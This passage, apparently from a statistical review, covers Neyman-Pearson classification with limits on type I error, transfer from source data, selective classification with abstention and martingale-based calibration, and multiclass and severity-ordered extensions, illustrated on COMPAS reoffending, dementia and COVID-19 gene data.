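- the highest target type I error of any classifier that meets the chosen source limit plus a margin, which shrinks as the number of source normal cases grows

As in the January paper, the type II bound includes the smaller of a target term and a source term. If the source and target distributions are identical, unlimited source data bring the type I bound down to α and the excess type II error to zero. At any finite sample size, the type I bound remains above α.

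The theorem also assumes enough target normal cases to make their margin at most 7α/16. With a limit α of 10% and a δ of 5%, this takes more than 60,000 cases for any convex loss. The experiments used 40, which is far too few for the theorem to apply.

Those experiments again concern heavy rain, with a 10% limit on type I error. Kalan and colleagues used 40 target cases and between 50 and 950 source cases from each class, tested on 1,700 target cases per class, and averaged over ten trials. With a related source, the procedure's type I error stayed close to 10%, whereas training on target data alone exceeded the limit by more and missed more heavy rain. With an unrelated source, training on the source alone missed a lot of heavy rain, and the procedure did about as well as training on target data alone. The neural networks in these experiments don't satisfy the theorem's convexity assumption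 either.

A classifier can be trained on borrowed data and still meet a strict limit on type I error, because the umbrella algorithm requires only the held-out normal cases to come from the target. If the limit is 10% and the user accepts a 5% chance of exceeding it, 29 held-out cases are enough, so a user with 40 target normal cases could train on the other 11 together with all the source data. The type I error would average 3.3%, well below the limit, so the classifier would miss more anomalies than one whose error is close to 10%.

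## Limiting several errors at once, with the option to abstain

Limiting type I error does not let the user control how many anomalies the classifier misses. In the running example, the best classifier with a 5% false-alarm rate misses 36% of anomalies. No classifier that decides every case can bring both errors below 15.9%, however much data it learns from, because the two bell curves overlap. Rava and Gang therefore let the classifier leave some cases undecided, for a person or a further test to settle, and limit both errors among the cases it decides.

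### Selective errors and the two-threshold oracle

Each selective error is a rate among the decided cases of one true class:

selective type I error = P₀(flagged) / P₀(decided)

selective type II error = P₁(cleared) / P₁(decided)

P₀ and P₁ are probabilities under class 0 and class 1, and clearing a case means assigning it to class 0. If the classifier decides every case, the two error probabilities are the ordinary type I and type II errors. The user sets a limit on each and aims to leave as few cases undecided as possible.

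Limiting the error rate among all decided cases would not have the same effect, because that rate, like total error, can be low even if the classifier labels every anomaly as normal.

Rava and Gang prove that the oracle puts two thresholds on the likelihood ratio. It flags cases above the upper threshold, clears cases below the lower one and leaves the rest undecided. Discrete data may again require a random choice at a threshold. Two thresholds are enough because any rule can be rearranged to flag the same share of cases at the highest ratios and clear the same share at the lowest. This leaves the total number of decisions unchanged and cannot raise either selective error. The table gives the oracle's thresholds on the score in the running example, with the same limit on both errors.

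| Limit on each selective error | Clear up to | Flag above | Undecided | Anomalies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 84% |
| 10% | 0.60 | 1.40 | 19% | 73% |
| 5% | 0.09 | 1.91 | 43% | 54% |
| 1% | −0.90 | 2.90 | 81% | 18% |

The best pair of thresholds doesn't depend on how common anomalies are, because the same pair decides the most cases in both classes. Clearing more cases adds correct decisions among the normal cases, which permits more false alarms, so the upper threshold can be lower. Likewise, flagging more cases allows the lower threshold to be higher.

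### Calibrating two thresholds

With a learned score, the user has to find the thresholds from held-out cases. These must include anomalies, whereas the single-threshold umbrella algorithm doesn't need held-out anomalies. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train a score, and compute it for held-out cases of both classes.
2. For every pair of thresholds taken from the held-out scores, count the decided cases and the errors in each true class.
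3. Keep the pairs whose counts give strong enough evidence, in both classes, that the population selective error is below its limit.
4. Merge the pairs that pass into one rule. If none passes, leave every case undecided.

The evidence in the third step is an average of likelihood ratios. For a class with e errors and k correct decisions,

B(e, k) = (1/α) ∫ (r/α)^e × ((1 − r)/(1 − α))^k dr

where r runs from 0 to α. The integrand compares how well an error rate of r explains the counts with how well a rate of exactly α does. With a 10% limit, 60 decisions without an error give B ≈ 91, and one error among the 60 reduces it to about 13.5.

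An ordinary binomial test would be enough for a single pair chosen in advance. But 1,000 held-out cases give about half a million pairs, so one that violates a limit may pass by chance. Rava and Gang account for the whole search with a single random process in each class.

If each coin toss is an "error" with probability α and we recompute B after every toss, the next toss multiplies the integrand by r/α with probability α and by (1 − r)/(1 − α) with probability 1 − α. This factor averages 1, so B is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is always its current value. B starts at 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever exceeds c is at most 1/c. Because the number of held-out cases is finite, Rava and Gang can compute this probability exactly and use a smaller critical value than Ville's inequality would give.

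The remaining step connects every pair of thresholds to the same coin tosses. For the normal cases with a 10% limit, we start one region at the highest scores and another at the lowest, and widen them so that the lower region always holds nine times as much of the normal distribution as the upper one. We then list the held-out normal cases in the order the regions reach them. Each case has a 10% chance of being reached from the top, independently of the others, so the list behaves like the coin tosses.

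A pair breaks the limit if more than a tenth of the normal cases it decides are false alarms. When the lower region first covers everything such a pair clears, the upper region does not yet cover everything it flags, so neither region has reached an undecided case. If the pair decides m held-out cases, k of them correctly, all k are among the first m on the list. At most m − k of those m were then reached from the top, so they include no more errors than the pair made. B falls as errors rise, so the martingale at step m is at least as high as the pair's B. A bad pair can pass only if the martingale exceeds the critical value at some step, and this one event covers every bad pair.

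Merging relies on the same trade-off between the thresholds as the oracle. It combines the highest lower threshold and the lowest upper threshold among the passing pairs. The merged rule raises the same number of false alarms as the pair that supplied the upper threshold and clears at least as many normal cases, so it passes the check on normal cases. Comparing it with the pair that supplied the lower threshold shows in the same way that it passes the check on anomalies. If the two thresholds cross, a single threshold decides every case.

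### The joint guarantee

With probability at least 1 − δ, both population selective errors are within their limits. This holds at any sample size and for any score, provided that the held-out and future cases of each class are independent draws from one distribution, and that the user fixes the score and both limits before looking at the held-out data. With δ at 5%, each class gets a tolerance of 1 − √0.95, or 2.53%, because the two held-out samples are independent and their success probabilities multiply.

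At this tolerance, the umbrella algorithm needs at least 35 held-out cases for a 10% limit and 72 for a 5% limit. Here the minimum applies to anomalies as well as normal cases, which could rule out the method where anomalies are very scarce.

The guarantee still holds if the class proportions change but the distribution within each class stays the same, because the checks count cases only within each true class. For example, the thresholds remain valid if anomalies go from 1% to 10% of cases. The overall share of undecided cases can still change if the classifier abstains more often on one class than on the other.

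Calibration leaves more cases undecided than the best pair for the same score would. Rava and Gang show that, under smoothness conditions, the extra share shrinks at least as fast as √(ln n/n), where n is the size of the smaller held-out class. Without these conditions, the extra share may not shrink at all. If a useless score is uniform between 0 and 1 in both classes and both limits are 50%, a threshold at one half decides every case and exactly meets both limits. No rule that decides any cases can do better than exactly meet both limits, so no finite sample can show that such a rule meets them. The procedure then leaves every case undecided with probability at least 1 − δ, however large the sample.

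### Comparison with Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general way to choose settings under several limits. For each candidate setting, the user tests the hypothesis that at least one error exceeds its limit, and keeps the setting if they can reject that hypothesis using held-out data. A multiple-testing correction keeps the probability of any wrong rejection below δ, so the user may pick whichever remaining setting works best. The method applies to many kinds of error, including ones that don't rise or fall steadily with the setting.

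The Bonferroni correction can be very strict because it divides δ by the number of candidates. With 5,000 candidates and a δ of 5%, a setting passes only if its p-value is at most 0.001%. Angelopoulos and colleagues also offer fixed-sequence testing, where the user orders the candidates before seeing the held-out data, tests each at the full δ and stops at the first failure. This works well if the order is good, but a single early failure leaves all later candidates untested.

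Rava and Gang compared their procedure with two versions of Learn then Test. One used Holm's correction, a refinement of Bonferroni's, and the other used a fixed order based on the training data. The simulations had 10% limits, a 5% tolerance and 5,000 repetitions. One simulation used bell curves with 500 held-out cases per class, and it matches the running example when the curves are two standard deviations apart. The other placed the classes in concentric rings and used a boosted classifier with 100 held-out cases per class. The table shows the average share of undecided cases in these simulations and in a study of real data on reoffending.

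| Data | Oracle | Rava and Gang | Learn then Test, fixed order | Learn then Test, Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curves, distance 2 | 19.4% | 42.2% | 42.6% | 69.2% |
| Bell curves, distance 3 | 0% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 5.9% |
| Rings, distance 1.0 | 0% | 20.1% | 77.6% | 99.9% |
| Rings, distance 1.2 | 0% | 12.9% | 35.8% | 93.2% |
| Reoffending, 20% limits | – | 95.8% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| Reoffending, 25% limits | – | 64.0% | 79.0% | 74.2% |
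| Reoffending, 30% limits | – | 35.5% | 42.8% | 40.9% |

On the bell-curve data, the fixed order did about as well as the new procedure, because a well-fitted linear score ranks the candidates correctly in training. On the ring data, the boosted classifier's training errors were lower than its true errors, so the fixed order often began with pairs that failed.

In both simulations, Rava and Gang's procedure exceeded a limit in at most 0.54% of repetitions, far below the 5% it was allowed. In the running example, it left as many cases undecided as the oracle would with limits of about 5.2% instead of 10%. The procedure is this conservative partly because the martingale argument also covers bad pairs that the procedure would never select, including pairs that fail the other class's check. A method by Ndaoud and colleagues, which only requires the empirical errors to meet the limits, left fewer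 cases undecided but exceeded a limit in 36% to 77% of repetitions.

### Predicting reoffending

The real data cover 6,172 people in Broward County, Florida, each with a score for risk of reoffending from a tool called COMPAS. Class 0 is the 3,363 people with no recorded offence in the following two years, so a type I error is predicting that such a person will reoffend. The classifier's score came from a logistic regression on age, number of earlier offences and the COMPAS score. In each of 1,000 random partitions, Rava and Gang used 500 people for training, 4,000 for calibration and 1,672 for testing.

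With 25% limits, the procedure with the option to abstain made no decision for 64% of people. The 95th percentiles of its selective type I and type II errors on the test samples were 24.6% and 24.5%. The umbrella algorithm, which decided every case, kept type I error near or below 25%, but its type II errors were well above that limit.

Learn then Test with a fixed order found no acceptable pair in 342 of the 1,000 partitions and so left everyone undecided, while the new procedure left everyone undecided in only one. In the other 658 partitions, Learn then Test left about 68% undecided, so most of its disadvantage comes from those 342. In a second study, which used 20% error limits and data on 30,000 credit-card clients, the new procedure left 58.7% undecided and the Holm version 64.2%.

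The three predictors provide little information for telling the classes apart. Even with error rates of up to a quarter allowed in each class, the procedure made no prediction for nearly two thirds of people.

### What a selective error rate can hide

A low selective error doesn't mean that the classifier catches most anomalies. Suppose the user in the running example limits selective type I error to 1% and selective type II error to 20%. The oracle then flags 33% of anomalies, clears 8% and leaves 59% undecided. Its selective type II error is 20% because that rate counts only the anomalies it decides on. An ordinary classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate flags more anomalies, 37%.

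Rava and Gang define the selective errors of a classifier that never decides as zero, so such a classifier meets any limits. With 20% limits on the reoffending data, their procedure abstained for everyone in 570 of the 1,000 partitions, and each of these partitions counts as a zero in the error distributions. In the other 430, it abstained for about 90% of people on average. Reports of selective errors therefore need to include the share of each class that the classifier decided.

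The overall error rate also depends on how the undecided cases are handled. With 5% limits on both errors in the running example, the oracle wrongly flags 2.8% of all normal cases and leaves 43% of them undecided. If reviewers get a fifth of the undecided normal cases wrong, the oracle and reviewers together wrongly flag about 11.5% of normal cases. That is lower than the 15.9% from a single threshold at 1, but more than twice the 5% limit.

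### More than two classes

Tian and Feng allow any number of classes and let the user limit the error rates of several of them while minimising a weighted sum of the error rates. As with two classes, the limits may be incompatible. Their method assigns a multiplier to each limit, as in the two-class problem. For any multipliers, the minimum of the penalised objective is a lower bound on the weighted error of any classifier that meets the limits. If the weights sum to 1, the weighted error cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 means that no classifier meets all the limits.

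In practice the method computes the bound from estimates, so it can wrongly report infeasibility, as it sometimes did on small simulated samples. It also controls the errors only approximately. Each error is at most its limit plus a term that vanishes as the sample grows, and the user cannot set a tolerance δ. Zhang and colleagues extend the approach to mislabelled data with the same kind of guarantee.

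Tian and Feng's study of 302 people in a dementia research programme shows the difficulty with small classes. They aimed to limit the error rate to 10% for people without dementia and 2% for people with Alzheimer's disease. Several versions of their method missed these targets, and one often reported that the targets were infeasible. Guaranteeing the 2% limit with 95% probability would need 149 held-out cases of Alzheimer's disease, but the whole dataset had only 89.

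Limits on several errors are always compatible if the classes are ordered by severity and the user restricts only mistakes in one direction. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) limits under-classification, which means assigning a patient to a less severe class than the true one. A classifier that assigns every patient to the most severe class never under-classifies, so at least one classifier always meets the limits.

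With three classes, the algorithm sets two thresholds in sequence. It first sets a threshold on the estimated probability of severe disease, using the ranked scores of held-out severe patients. It then uses held-out moderate patients to set a second threshold, which separates moderate from healthy among the patients below the first. Moderate patients already classed as severe can't be under-classified, so the algorithm can relax the second threshold. In a simulation with 5% limits and logistic regression, relaxing the second threshold this way cut the share of healthy cases classed as moderate from 8.2% to 4.6%. The algorithm also tries lower values of the first threshold and keeps the combination with the fewest remaining errors on further held-out data.

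Wang and colleagues tested it on gene activity in blood cells from 864 people, of whom 318 had severe COVID-19, 353 had mild or moderate disease and 193 were healthy. They set both limits and both tolerances to 20%. The 80th percentile of each under-classification error over 50 random splits stayed within the limit across four ways of summarising the gene data and three training methods. The table gives average errors for logistic regression with the best summary (one number per gene) and the worst (one number per cell type).

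| Error | Best summary, ordinary | Best summary, hierarchical | Worst summary, ordinary | Worst summary, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe classed as moderate or healthy | 24.1% | 16.9% | 46.6% | 17.2% |
| Moderate classed as healthy | 10.8% | 13.1% | 15.3% | 9.1% |
| Moderate classed as severe | 21.6% | 30.5% | 28.0% | 64.0% |
| Healthy classed as severe | 5.0% | 9.3% | 26.7% | 58.7% |
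| All cases classed wrongly | 26.7% | 28.5% | 49.1% | 54.2% |

Wang and colleagues describe the rise in total error as slight, which is fair for the best summary, but with the worst one the algorithm met its limits by calling most moderate patients and most healthy people severe. Each limit has its own tolerance, so two tolerances of 20% guarantee only a probability of at least 60% that both limits hold. A user who wants that probability to be at least 95% could set each tolerance to 2.5%.
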